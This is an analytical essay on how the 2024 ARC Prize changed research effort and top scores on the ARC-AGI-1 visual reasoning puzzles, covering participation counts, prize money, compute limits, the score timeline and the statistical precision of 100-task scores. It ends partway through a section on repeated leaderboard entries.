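# What the 2024 ARC Prize did to research effort and scores on the ARC puzzles

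## The puzzles, the slow years and the prize

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of small visual puzzles that François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published in 2019 as a test of machine intelligence. People with no training solve most of the puzzles, but for almost five years AI systems solved few. In 2020 the best program solved about 21% of a hidden test set, and by the end of 2023 the record had risen to about 34%. On 11 June 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop opened ARC Prize 2024, a contest with a prize pool of over $1 million. Five months later the record was 55.5%.

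The obvious explanation is that hardly anyone had tried the puzzles until the prize brought money and publicity. But the puzzles may also simply have been hard, and the language models of 2024 were far better than those of 2020. The cause matters beyond this contest because people often cite a flat benchmark score as evidence that AI methods have reached a limit, and it is poor evidence of that if almost nobody was working on the benchmark.

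### What a task looks like

An ARC task shows the solver a few pairs of coloured grids, each pair an input and its output, and then one more input on its own. The solver must draw the missing output without any written instructions.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, which the organisers wrote for contestants, includes a very simple puzzle. Every grid is two cells by two, and numbers stand for colours, with 0 as the background. In the first example, the input has a 1 in the top left corner and 0 everywhere else, and the output is four 1s. In the second, a single 4 in the bottom left corner becomes four 4s, and in the third, a single 6 becomes four 6s. The test input has a single 8 in the bottom right corner. The hidden rule is to fill the grid with the one colour that isn't the background, so the answer is four 8s.

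Most tasks are much more complex. In *Fast and flexible*, Johnson, Vong and colleagues (2021) describe one where the solver must line up a red and a yellow object with a blue one, and another where the solver must count the objects and return the most common one. In a third, a small square of four colours shows how to colour the four quarters of a green shape.

*ARC Prize 2024*, the organisers' technical report (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), describes the format. Each task has at least two example pairs, usually three. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell is one of ten colours. The solver gets two attempts at each test input, and an attempt scores only if the size of the grid and the colour of every cell are correct.

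The tasks assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the notion of an object, counting and symmetry, which children have by about the age of four. Each task is supposed to follow its own rule, so that studying old tasks helps little with new ones. Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop* (2024), that the point was to defeat memorisation, which he regards as the main thing large language models do. He also admitted that the collection falls short of this ideal, since some tasks resemble one another and some may resemble puzzles already online.

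### The four sets

Chollet's collection has 1,000 tasks. The organisers renamed it ARC-AGI in 2024, and it became ARC-AGI-1 once a successor appeared in 2025. It now falls into four parts:

| Set | Tasks | Who can see it | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 400, easier | Everyone | Learning the format and building a solver |
| Public evaluation | 400, harder | Everyone | Checking a solver during development |
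| Semi-private | 100, harder | Unpublished, but sent to companies' models during tests | Testing systems that call commercial models over the internet |
| Private | 100, harder | Nobody outside the contest | Official scores |

The private set is the one to use for comparing scores across years. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* page, the same 100 tasks decided the contests of 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024, so easier questions cannot explain a rise in scores over that time. But the set is small, with each task worth about one point, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that contestants had received about 10,000 scores on it by the end of 2024. Each score reveals a little about the hidden answers, so a team that resubmits often enough can unintentionally tune its program to them.

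Scores on different sets of tasks can't be compared directly. The program that won the 2020 contest solved 57.5% of the 40 training tasks that Johnson and colleagues tested it on, but about 21% of the private set. It is less clear how much the public evaluation set and the private set differ. The organisers meant them to be equally hard but later conceded, based on what they called anecdotal evidence, that they probably were not.

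### How well people do, and where 85% came from

Two people tested the private tasks when Chollet made them. They scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every task. This shows that at least one person could solve each task, but two testers are too few to show how a typical person would do.

Two studies from New York University tested people on ARC puzzles, using paid workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. In the 2021 study, Johnson and colleagues gave 95 people ten tasks each from a pool of 40, which came from the training set and excluded tasks with large grids. People had three attempts at each task, and the average success rate across tasks was 83.8%.

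A much larger study, *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), followed in September 2024. It tested 1,729 people across all 800 published tasks, with ten to twelve people on each. With three attempts again allowed, average accuracy was 76.2% on the training tasks and 64.2% on the public evaluation tasks. With two attempts, the number that contest programs get, the averages were 72.6% and 60.2%. Still, 790 of the 800 tasks were solved by at least one person.

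So the organisers' usual phrase, "easy for humans", needs some care. In a group of ten strangers, at least one will almost certainly solve a given task, but a single stranger will miss more than a third of the harder ones. The tasks aren't always quick, either. The ARC Prize Foundation, in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), puts the average at about 30 seconds, but the workers whom LeGris and colleagues timed took more than four minutes per attempt on training tasks and more than six on evaluation tasks, much of it spent drawing the answer cell by cell. LeGris and colleagues roughly estimate that people who got the answer right spent about one minute thinking on training tasks and a minute and a half on evaluation tasks.

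The contest's target of 85% comes from the smaller study. At the launch, the organisers presented 85% as the average human score on the public evaluation set. A reader objected that the published research covered only the easier training tasks, and the next day ARC Prize (2024) withdrew the claim but kept the target. The organisers had considered goals as high as 95% to 100% and called their choice "somewhat arbitrary". They defended 85% as high enough to count as solving the benchmark and low enough to allow for flaws in it.

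The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024), suspected that 84% overstated what people would manage on the harder sets, and the larger study soon confirmed this. A score of 85% would be well above the average paid worker's score on the public evaluation tasks, though below those of the two original testers. A program that misses the target therefore isn't necessarily worse than an ordinary person.

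### Three contests in four years

The first contest opened in February 2020 on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. It ran for three months with $20,000 in prizes (TechTalks, 2020). The winner, who competed as "icecuber", scored 20.6%, which later accounts round to 20% or 21%.

That program used program search. It combined hand-written grid operations from a library into short programs, kept the ones that turned every example input into its matching output, and ran those on the test input. According to Chollet and colleagues, no entry based on deep learning scored above 1% in 2020, and GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, scored 0% on the public evaluation set when prompted directly.

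Lab42, a Swiss non-profit AI laboratory, revived the contest in 2022 and 2023 as the ARCathon, with $100,000 in prizes each time. ARC Prize's timeline lists Michael Hodel as the 2022 winner. He later wrote one of the strongest libraries of grid operations for program search. In 2023, Team SM and Jack Cole's MindsAI tied for first place with 30% on the private set. MindsAI used a language model instead of program search.

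Winning scores understate what was possible at each date, because anyone could combine several programs into one entry. Academia Raetica, a research association in eastern Switzerland, said in a release on the 2022 round that the best result from the 2020 programs was 29%, reached by combining existing solutions. Mitchell gives 31% for the top two entries of 2020 together. The record rose only three to five points above those combined scores before the end of 2023, so progress in those years was even slower than the winning scores suggest.

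Sources also give different figures for the record when the 2024 contest opened. ARC Prize's timeline lists 30% as the winning score of the 2023 ARCathon. The technical report's text gives 33% as MindsAI's result at the end of the 2023 competition, but its chart of record scores shows 34.3%. The organisers' post of 12 June 2024 gives 34%, as does Mitchell, who wrote that summer.

The best starting figure is 34%. It agrees with the chart, which is the most precise record, and with what people following the contest believed at the time. The 33% figure looks like loose rounding of the same result. Scores can include fractions of a point because some tasks have more than one test grid. The choice of starting figure makes little difference, because the rise during the 2024 contest was about 21 points from the chart's figure and 25.5 from the lowest one. Both are larger than the gap of roughly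 14 points between the 2020 winner and the record at the end of 2023.

### The rules of ARC Prize 2024

Knoop co-founded Zapier, a company whose software connects other web applications, and personally put up $1 million. In the interview with Patel, Knoop recalled coming back to ARC after 2022 and expecting language models to have solved it, as they had other benchmarks, but the scores had hardly changed.

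The founders wanted more people to know this and more researchers to try new ideas. Chollet hoped to steer the field back towards general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *$1 million ARC Prize aims to refocus researchers on general AI research*. Both founders also complained that the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their methods.

Because of that complaint, the rules let a team collect prize money only if it put its code in the public domain. They also said that if somebody beat the benchmark in private, the contest would continue until somebody else did so openly. The grand prize, for the first team to reach 85% on the private set, was $500,000 at the launch and $600,000 by the close. Smaller prizes went to the year's best scores and papers, whether or not anyone reached 85%.

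Entries ran on Kaggle's machines without internet access, to prevent cheating and keep the private tasks secret. This ruled out GPT-4 and all other models available only as online services. Each entry had 12 hours on one P100, a graphics processor that was already several years old, or about seven minutes per task. A side leaderboard with no prizes, ARC-AGI-Pub, let people use the large commercial models. It allowed up to $10,000 in fees per entry, compared with roughly $10 worth of computing on Kaggle, and scored entries on the semi-private and public evaluation sets.

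Six months after the launch, ARC Prize described the contest as an experiment to find out whether AI needed new ideas. The experiment was flawed because the organisers raised the computing limit when they changed the prize. Earlier rounds had allowed only five hours on a weaker processor. ARC Prize said it raised the limit because the program that scored 34% in 2023 had used all of its time. Some of the gain after June 2024 could therefore have come from running much the same program for longer.

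### Neglect, difficulty or missing tools

The two founders gave different explanations of the slow years in the same interview. Knoop had spent a year asking people in the field about ARC and found that "very few people even knew it existed". Patel had the same experience with friends who were seasoned machine-learning researchers. By this account, scores stayed low from neglect, because the available tools would have sufficed but too few capable people tried. ARC Prize's guide for contestants includes a similar view, Chollet's belief that such an unexplored benchmark still has plenty of easy gains.

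When Knoop asked why so few people knew of ARC, Chollet replied that researchers flock to a benchmark after some group has made a first breakthrough on it, and that ARC had produced none because existing techniques could not cope with it. He added that the big laboratories had tried it, done badly and published nothing, but he did not name any of them. On this account, more people using the tools of the time would still have made little progress. The technical report likewise attributes the stall to a lack of progress towards general intelligence. If Chollet is right, the difficulty of the puzzles kept the number of contestants small, so that number alone cannot show that ARC was neglected.

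Patel told Chollet that many researchers who believed in larger models agreed that a system must adapt to each new puzzle, but expected this ability to be fairly simple to add once the underlying models were good enough. Chollet replied that adaptation was the whole problem. Still, Patel's argument suggests that progress may have been slow because it depended on models and hardware that companies were still developing for other purposes. The technical report gives some support to this explanation, since it credits language models that could write code, from 2023 onwards, with making the search for programs more efficient.

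If neglect caused the slow progress, a jump in effort should make scores climb within months using existing methods, and the same effort in 2021 would have done nearly as well. If difficulty was the cause, newcomers should cluster a little above the old record, with small gains from tuning and combining programs, until someone has an idea that more effort can't guarantee.

If progress was slow because the tools were missing, the crowd should get little out of the old methods and a lot out of the new ones. Winning programs should depend on models that had only recently been released, and scores should rise at about the same time among people who never entered the contest. Both this explanation and difficulty imply that a larger crowd would have achieved little in 2021. But if difficulty caused the stall, an insight into this kind of puzzle ended it, whereas if missing tools caused it, the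 stall ended because of better general-purpose models that arrived whether or not anyone cared about ARC.

The tools were changing when the prize launched in June 2024. OpenAI had released GPT-4o, a faster and cheaper successor to GPT-4, the month before. The number of capable models that anyone could download was growing, and the contest had raised its computing limit. Any of these three changes could explain a jump in the score after the launch. Choosing between them requires knowing which methods produced the jump, when those methods first became possible, and how far older methods would have gone with the same effort.

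## Participation, money and attention before and after the launch

Neglect can explain why scores stayed low only if few people worked on the puzzles before June 2024, which is roughly true of 2022 and 2023 but not of 2020. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that 913 teams entered the first contest, held on Kaggle in 2020, and 1,430 entered ARC Prize 2024, an increase of 57%. The 2020 contest lasted three months and the 2024 contest five, so teams joined each at a rate of roughly 300 a month.

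Far fewer people took part between the 2020 and 2024 contests, and there was no contest in 2021. In Sequoia Capital's *Zapier’s Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI*, a podcast interview two weeks after the launch, Knoop said that about 300 teams had entered the 2023 ARCathon. The 2024 contest was almost five times as large, but ARC had already had an audience in 2020 and lost it, so the prize did not create one from almost nothing.

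The prizes rose from $20,000 in 2020 to $100,000 in 2023, but the number of teams fell by two-thirds. The move from Kaggle to Lab42 probably explains much of this, because Kaggle has many regular competitors who browse its open contests, while Lab42 had to find its own. Some of the 2020 teams may also have left because they had made no progress. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) quotes a member of the team that came second, who wrote that none of the 914 participants (one more than the official count) had found "a satisfying, AI-focused solution".

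An earlier contest had therefore already drawn almost two-thirds as many entrants as the 2024 one, and it left the record at about 21%. The number of entrants alone can't explain why the two contests' results differed. Scores could still have stayed flat in the years after the earlier contest because the puzzles got little attention, or because of who was working on them. Knoop said that, as far as he knew, almost everyone in the 2023 contest came from outside AI research, from fields such as physics or video-game programming. He didn't mind this, because he thought an outsider was more likely to find the breakthrough.

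### Who had heard of the puzzles

An informal survey by Knoop suggests that most professional researchers hadn't heard of ARC before the launch. He asked friends and researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area. About 90% knew who Chollet was, but only 10–20% had heard of ARC. Knoop thought half of those were confusing it with one of about five other AI tests with the same name, which would mean that only 5–10% knew the puzzles.

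This is weak evidence. Knoop did not say how many people he had asked, he was estimating the proportions from memory, and he was promoting a prize meant to make ARC better known. His friends in one region are also not a representative sample of the field. Other accounts are consistent with his, though. Patel's machine-learning friends had not heard of ARC. Neither had Greg Kamradt, who worked on AI applications and later helped to run the contest. In *How the cofounder of Zapier recruited me* (2024), he recalls having to ask Knoop early that year what ARC was. Even if the true share was three times what Knoop remembered, most of the people he asked would not have known the puzzles.

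This is consistent with the 913 teams that entered the Kaggle contest in 2020. Kaggle contestants and researchers at AI companies are largely different groups, so a test can be well known to contestants but obscure to those researchers.

### The publicity campaign

Knoop told Sequoia Capital's hosts that progress was limited by the supply of ideas, and that the best way to get more was to "blow up awareness" of ARC. The day after the launch, ARC Prize argued that a fairly small sum could do a lot to raise awareness.

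The organisers spent hundreds of hours on a website where visitors could play the puzzles, and they timed the founders' interview with Patel for launch day. In the first 24 hours or so they counted 675,000 views on social media and 15,000 visits to the site. In the autumn they toured 14 American university programmes. In a review of the year, ARC Prize (2025) lists coverage in *Time*, *Nature*, *New Scientist* and *Forbes*, and reports 15,400 Twitter followers and 6,700 newsletter subscribers at the end of 2024.

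ARC became famous only after the 2024 contest had closed. The founders wrote in the same review that nearly everyone in technology had now heard of it, and they dated this to their December 2024 test of o3, an OpenAI model. The 2024 competitors had entered when ARC was getting much less attention. The later fame did little for participation, since 1,455 teams entered in 2025, almost the same number as the year before. Something other than awareness seems to have been limiting entries by then.

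### From sign-ups to serious entries

Kaggle counts anyone who joins a contest as an entrant, but a team appears on the leaderboard only once it has submitted a program. ARC Prize published running totals of entrants and leaderboard teams. The first row below comes from its post of 12 June. The summer figures are from *Community Newsletter 1* (2024), *Community Newsletter 2* (2024), *Community Newsletter 4* (2024) and *Community Newsletter 6* (2024). The last two rows are from *2024 Code Submissions Closed* (2024) and the announcement of the winners by ARC Prize (2024).

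| Date in 2024 | Entrants | Teams on the leaderboard | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | 700 | 30 | 70 |
| 22 June | 4,406 | 183 | 706 |
| 5 July | 6,539 | 434 | 1,882 |
| Late July | – | over 700 | nearly 4,000 |
| 30 August | over 11,000 | – | – |
| 11 November, day after the deadline | – | 1,451 | 19,423 |
| 6 December, after checks | – | 1,430 | 17,789 |

On 5 July there were 15 entrants for every team with a score. Some teams had several members, but most entrants had submitted nothing.

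The two final counts differ by 21 teams and 1,634 entries. Kaggle and ARC Prize checked the leaderboard between the two dates, so the most likely explanation is that they removed some teams for breaking the rules. If all the missing entries belonged to the missing teams, those teams submitted an average of 78 each, about six times the figure for all teams. People opening duplicate accounts to get round the daily limit on entries would produce this pattern, but this is a guess. The difference is too small to affect any comparison with 2020.

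The average team submitted about 12 entries over the five-month contest. By early July the organisers had cut the daily limit from five to three, to stop teams from tuning their programs to the hidden tasks, but a team could still submit 12 entries in four days. The leading teams presumably submitted many more than 12, in which case the typical team submitted fewer. Kamradt put the total at 10,000 on 21 October. If that round figure is about right, roughly half of all entries arrived in the last three weeks.

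Most teams also did no better than the free templates, which were working solvers that other people had published and newcomers could copy. In mid-July, as the sixth week began, ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 3* reported that six teams had beaten the templates. The leaderboard then had between 434 and about 700 teams, so this was roughly one team in a hundred. At the end of August only four teams had scores above 30%, and 30% was still below the record from before the contest.

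The six teams that beat the template are a minimum count of the serious teams, because a team with a new idea can work hard for months and still score lower than a solver that others have refined for years. MindsAI, joint winner of the 2023 ARCathon, set every new record up to the end of August, so the newcomers drawn by the publicity had not yet raised the top score.

In December the organisers argued that the puzzles had survived "five months of intense scrutiny", which they considered strong evidence that a solution did not yet exist. But only a small number of teams worked on the puzzles intensively, and some of those had started well before June. Most of the others submitted about a dozen entries and used a solver that someone else had written.

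### Startups, laboratories and papers

Companies that worked on ARC privately don't appear in these counts. When ARC Prize announced the winners, it said it knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had shifted their priorities to ARC, and that several large corporate laboratories had told it about new internal projects. A month later it counted at least eight efforts by organisations with more than $1 million in funding. It named Basis AI, Tufa Labs, Agemo and Symbolica, and said the other four were working in secret.

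If this is right, it is a bigger change than the rise in team numbers, because the ARCathons had lacked full-time researchers with their own computers. But these claims all come from the organisers, who had reason to want the prize to look influential. They did not name any of the large laboratories, and they gave no staff numbers, budgets or starting dates. A company that changed its plans in October 2024 could hardly have affected a contest that closed on 10 November, so some of this effort probably belongs to 2025.

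Knoop said he knew of a handful of large laboratories that had tried ARC several years earlier, perhaps on a smaller scale and with weaker models. This fits with Chollet's remark about their unpublished failures. Two people's recollections of unnamed companies are weak evidence, but they count a little against the idea that no expert had ever looked at the puzzles.

Researchers also submitted 47 papers to the contest. That number is weak evidence of how much ARC research had grown, because it covers only papers entered for a prize, and the paper prizes were generous. ARC Prize paid out more for papers than for high scores.

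### Money offered and money paid

*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) puts the prize money for 2024 at $1.1 million. More than half of that was the grand prize for reaching 85%, and nobody came close. ARC Prize paid $50,000 to the five teams with the best eligible scores, $75,000 to the three best papers and $2,500 each to five more papers. That makes $137,500, or one dollar in eight of the advertised sum. (The organisers' review of the year mentions only $125,000, because it leaves out the five smaller awards.)

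Even less money was guaranteed at the launch. Knoop said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that $100,000 would go to the year's best scores and papers whether or not anyone reached 85%. Lab42 had offered the same amount in 2023. Knoop also said he did not expect anyone to win the grand prize that year. A contestant who agreed with him was therefore competing for no more money than in 2023, and eventually against almost five times as many rivals. Others may have been more hopeful, and even a small chance at half a million dollars is worth pursuing. Still, prize money seems a poor explanation for the turnout, especially since $20,000 had attracted 913 teams in 2020.

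Entries to ARC-AGI-Pub, the side leaderboard with no prizes, also suggest that publicity mattered more than prize money. Within days of the launch, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt published a method for solving the puzzles with GPT-4o. Jeremy Berman, who finished first on the leaderboard, started because of Greenblatt's post. In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* (2024), Berman says that after reading it he wondered whether the big commercial models could go further if pushed hard enough. A joint team from MIT and Cornell came second, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), and both entries were open source.

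In the first two weeks, Knoop noticed two groups on Twitter. One agreed with the founders that AI needed new ideas, and the other wanted to prove them wrong by solving the puzzles with existing language models. Neither group needed prize money as a reason to take part. Money did help on the side leaderboard, where ARC Prize set aside $150,000 to reimburse people's computing costs, more than it paid in prizes for the whole contest.

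The effects of publicity and prize money are hard to separate completely, because the million dollars was a large part of the news. Kamradt believes that prize money draws in people who would otherwise have stayed out, and a $100,000 contest with the same podcasts and university tour might have received much less coverage. But if the money worked by attracting coverage, the advertised sum mattered more than the amount anyone could expect to win.

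### Why MindsAI gave up its prize

MindsAI had the best score in the contest, 55.5%, but was ineligible for prize money because it chose not to publish its code. The first prize of $25,000 went to the next team, the ARChitects. Mohamed Osman, a member of MindsAI, later said in an interview that $25,000 was not enough to justify sharing the team's full system, according to a summary on the website VoiceRank.

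By the time of the interview, MindsAI had joined Tufa Labs, a new research company in Zurich, and was aiming for 85% on the same puzzles with more time and computing power. Publishing in November would have given every competitor the strongest known solver while the grand prize was still unclaimed, and that may have mattered more to the team than the $25,000. ARC Prize admitted that its incentives for publishing did not suit well-funded teams, and gave MindsAI as the example.

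The size of the prize can't fully explain why MindsAI withheld its code in 2024, because the team published its code in the 2025 contest and received $5,000 for third place (ARC Prize, 2025). The cash awards seem to have been a minor part of why its members spent years on these puzzles. The team also didn't keep everything secret in 2024. By mid-July it had described its general approach in a podcast interview, so other teams could borrow the idea but had to write their own code.

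### Did difficulty keep people away?

Chollet explained ARC's obscurity by saying that researchers ignore a benchmark until somebody has made progress on it. If he is right, ARC was neglected partly because it was difficult. Knoop repeated this explanation to Sequoia Capital's hosts and added that a researcher at a big laboratory who saw the slowing scores might conclude that the time wasn't right and that there were plenty of other benchmarks to work on.

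The first contest seems to count against this argument. It drew 913 teams, even though Kaggle's chief technology officer, TechTalks reported, announced it as "the toughest Kaggle competition in a long time" and Chollet said publicly that he did not expect anyone to solve it fully within ten years. Chollet could fairly reply that he was talking about researchers, who need results they can publish, whereas people who enter Kaggle contests for fun don't need to succeed and may even prefer a hard one.

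The 2024 launch is a better test of Chollet's account, in which success comes first and attention follows. The puzzles were as hard as before and no new breakthrough had appeared, but 700 people signed up in about a day and more than 4,000 in 11 days, so here attention came first. The evidence from startups and laboratories is less clear, because some of them may have waited until scores began to climb, as Chollet would predict. Among everyone else, four people ended the puzzles' obscurity within weeks with a website, some podcast appearances and a large advertised prize. Somebody could probably have done the same in 2021.

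Chollet also gave Patel a second reason for the neglect of ARC, unrelated to its difficulty. He complained that language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room" and that everyone in AI was now working on some variation of the same thing. This explains the neglect in 2023 much better than in 2021, when the excitement over chatbots had not yet begun. The confusion over the name probably also reduced the attention ARC received.

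Chollet's argument better explains why people leave. Most of the 2020 participants did not return for the ARCathons, even for five times the prize money, and few of the teams that joined in the summer of 2024 had moved beyond the free templates by August. When months of work on a benchmark produce no visible gain, most newcomers will leave, and researchers will leave sooner than hobbyists because their careers depend on results. Publicity could attract entrants at any time, but they had little reason to keep working on the puzzles until they had a method that raised the score.

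## How the private-set score moved in 2024

The record rose from 34.3% to 55.5% in several steps, most of which ARC Prize announced. The dates below come mainly from its own list of posts, so a team may have reached a score a few days before the date shown.

| Date | Top score | Rise since the row above | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 20.6% | – | icecuber |
| End of 2023 | 34.3% | 13.7 points | MindsAI |
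| 21 June 2024 | 39% | 4.7 | MindsAI |
| 19 July | 41% | 2 | MindsAI |
| 22 July | 43% | 2 | MindsAI |
| 30 August | about 46% | 3 | MindsAI |
| 24 October | probably at least 53% | 7 or more | – |
| 10 November | 55.5% | 2.5 or less | MindsAI |

Progress had been slowing before the launch. In Chollet and colleagues' chart of yearly records, the score rose from 20.6% to 28.5%, then to 31.4%, and then to 34.3%. The first gain was almost eight points, and the next two were about three points each.

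The August figure of 46% is inferred. On 30 August, ARC Prize announced that the record had risen 13 points since the launch but did not give the score. A month earlier, it had described 43% as a 10-point rise, which implies a starting score of 33% and an August record of 46%.

The October figure is less certain. In an online talk on 24 October, published as *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024), Knoop said the record had risen by 20 points or more since the launch, which implies at least 53%. In the same talk, Chollet put the best results at "around 40 to 50%". He was describing the private and public leaderboards together, so Knoop's figure is probably more accurate for the contest. But if Chollet was right, the record rose by more than five points in the contest's last 17 days.

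Chollet and colleagues do not say in their report when the ARChitects reached 53.5%. It must have been after 30 August, when the record was well below that, and before the deadline on 10 November.

After the jump in June, the record climbed fairly steadily, by about 7 points in the ten weeks to the end of August and 9.5 in the ten weeks after that. It showed no sign of levelling off when the contest closed. Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman of MindsAI later reported a slightly higher private-set score of 58% for the final version of their system (Cole and Osman, *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, 2025).

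A day after the launch, the top score on the contest's own leaderboard was only 18%, according to ARC Prize, much lower than the record, because nobody had yet entered the program that held it. Most of the leaderboard's rise from 18% to 39% in ten days therefore came from the entry of that older program, and only the last five points were an improvement on the record.

### Who raised the record

The team that set the summer records was among the most experienced in the field. Cole and Osman had shared first place in the 2023 ARCathon, and by June 2024 they had teamed up with Michael Hodel, the 2022 winner. Cole and Osman write that Hodel had a significant impact on the team's results that year.

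Without MindsAI, the record would still have reached 53.5%, the ARChitects' score, but without either team it would have reached only 40%. Chollet and colleagues list the other four prize winners at 40%, 40%, 37% and 37%, three to six points above the old record. More than 1,400 other teams scored lower.

Apart from the ARChitects, even the best newcomers ended up just above the old record, so most of the field did as we would expect if difficulty had kept scores low. The ARChitects had not competed in the earlier contests but almost caught the veterans within five months, as we would expect if neglect had kept scores low, although only one of 1,430 teams did this. Barbadillo's *Solution Summary* (2024) describes one of the two entries that scored 40%. That entry used a publicly available language model and test-time training, as the two leading systems did, so having the right general approach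 was not enough to match them.

### The rate before and after the launch

From the end of May 2020 to the end of 2023, the record rose 13.7 points in about 3.6 years, or 3.8 points a year. From the prize's launch to its deadline, it rose 21.2 points in 152 days, or 51 points a year, about 13 times the earlier rate.

Percentage points may not be a fair measure of progress, because a gain from 20% to 30% may not take the same work as a gain from 45% to 55%. A common alternative is the odds, the share of tasks solved divided by the share not solved. The odds were 0.26 at the first contest's 20.6%, 0.52 at 34.3% and 1.25 at 55.5%. They doubled over 3.6 years, then grew by a factor of 2.4 in five months.

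The log-odds of a score *p*, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), rise by the same amount each time the odds double, so they can be used to compare rates of progress. They rose by 0.70 in the slow years, or about 0.20 a year, and by 0.87 during the contest, or 2.1 a year. On this scale, progress was 11 times as fast during the contest.

The log-odds ratio is lower because each percentage point adds less to the log-odds near 50%, and the 2024 gains were closer to that level. Going from 20% to 21% adds about 0.06, while going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04. A third method, which measures the share of unsolved tasks that contestants solved, gives a ratio of about 18. No scale is clearly correct, because nobody knows how the effort needed to solve one more task changes as the score rises.

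The choice of starting date affects the ratio even more, because the five months between the end of 2023 and the launch can be counted with either the slow years or the fast ones.

| Treatment of January to June 2024 | Ratio in points | Ratio in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Leave these months out | 13 | 11 |
| Add them to the slow years | 15 | 12 |
| Add them, and the jump to 39%, to the slow years | 9 | 8 |
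| Add them to the contest | 6 | 5 |

The last row assumes that MindsAI kept improving its program through the first half of 2024 but had no contest in which to show it. That is plausible, because the team had just won and wanted to go further. If so, the speed-up began before the prize and was about half as large as in the headline comparison.

The years between the 2020 and 2024 contests also look slow partly because they followed a rapid rise. The 2020 contestants started from scratch and reached 20.6% in three months, gaining about as many points as the 2024 contestants did in five months. Scores rose quickly during both of these large Kaggle contests and little in the years between, when the field was much smaller. This pattern is consistent with progress having been slow because few people were working on the puzzles, but the 2020 contestants still had the easiest fifth of the tasks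 to solve, so their 20 points were probably easier to gain.

### The first eleven days

MindsAI scored 39% so soon after the launch that the prize can hardly have caused the research behind the score. A team with a new idea would have had to write the code, train a model and fix its mistakes before submitting an entry, which could then take 12 hours to run.

Two weeks into the contest, Knoop told Sequoia Capital's hosts that Cole's technique alone had raised the record from 30% to nearly 40%. Cole and Osman say that an early version of their 2024 system won the 2023 ARCathon, so the program that scored 39% was a later version of the one that had scored 34%.

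Several things could have added five points to the score. One is work MindsAI had already done. ARC Prize made the private set unavailable from the 2024 deadline until the next contest, and if Lab42 did the same after the 2023 ARCathon, any improvement from the following months would have shown up only in June. Hodel's arrival may also have helped. The more generous computing limit and luck are also possible causes, and both could have inflated the later scores too.

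### More computing per entry

In 2024 the limit on running time was 12 hours on a P100 processor. ARC Prize put the earlier limit at five hours, while Knoop remembered it as between two and five, so the new limit was 2.4 to 6 times as long.

Figures from Knoop and Chollet's talk give a rough estimate of how many points that was worth. Greenblatt's method, which had GPT-4o write candidate programs, scored 43% with 2,048 programs per puzzle. Greenblatt found that accuracy rose by about the same number of points each time he doubled the number of programs. Knoop said that beating the benchmark this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle. If beating it means scoring 85%, the score would have to rise 42 points over 15 to 16 doublings, or about 2.7 points per doubling.

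At that rate, running 2.4 times as long would add about three points, and running six times as long would add about seven. The faster processor would add a little more. This estimate is rough, because Greenblatt's program wrote and checked code, whereas MindsAI's retrained a model on each puzzle, and the two may gain from extra time at different rates. Still, it suggests that the extra time and faster processor could explain most or all of the jump to 39%, but not the whole rise to 55.5%.

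Other evidence suggests that the longer time limit mattered. Knoop said that the best 2024 entries used all the time allowed, as MindsAI's 2023 program had. *The LLM ARChitect* (Franzen et al., 2024) explains that the ARChitects also retrained on the hidden puzzles within the 12 hours. Under the old limit, they would have had to retrain less or try fewer candidate answers. The cleanest check would be to run MindsAI's 2023 program under the 2024 limit.

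Whatever the extra time added to the score came from a change in the rules, not from the number of people working on the puzzles. A lack of tools doesn't explain the gain well either, because the P100 had been on sale since 2016 and the organisers of the first contest could have offered the same 12 hours.

### How precise a score on 100 tasks can be

A test of 100 tasks gives only a rough measure of a program's ability. If the private tasks are a random draw from a much larger collection of similar puzzles, the standard error of a score *p* on *n* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A score of 55.5% on 100 tasks then has a standard error of 5.0 points and a 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) of about 46% to 65%. For 34.3%, the interval is about 25% to 44%.

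If MindsAI had earned the two scores on two separate sets of 100 tasks each, the standard error of the difference would be 6.9 points. The 21-point rise would then have a confidence interval of roughly 8 to 35 points. Chance alone would be a poor explanation for the rise, but its true size would be very uncertain.

Two scores on the same tasks can be compared more precisely than that. If the private set contains many easy puzzles, both scores rise, and the effect largely cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The difference depends only on the tasks that one program solved and the other did not. If the later program solved *b* tasks that the earlier one missed, and missed *c* that the earlier one solved, the standard error of the difference in points is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/100).

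If the 2024 program solved 21 tasks that the earlier one missed, and missed none that the earlier one solved, the standard error is 4.1 points and the interval is 13 to 29 points. If it gained 26 tasks and lost 5, the interval is 11 to 31 points. Both intervals are narrower than the one for separate sets and far from zero.

The individual increases are much less certain. For example, a rise from 34% to 39% could mean that the new version solved eight tasks the old one had missed and missed three the old one had solved. If each of those 11 tasks had been equally likely to go either way, chance would produce a split at least that uneven more than one time in five. Chance could also easily explain the two-point gap between MindsAI and the ARChitects, so the order of the top two teams means little. But it could plausibly explain the 13.5-point gap between the ARChitects and the next eligible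 team only if their programs had got different results on about half of the tasks.

### Repeated entries on the same tasks

Repeated entries also gave contestants more chances to get a lucky score. These programs involve some randomness, so the same one can score differently on two runs, and the leaderboard shows only a team's best result. If repeated runs typically vary by two points around their average, the best of 30 will be about four points above it. The limit was five entries a day, so a team could have made up to 55 in the first 11 days.

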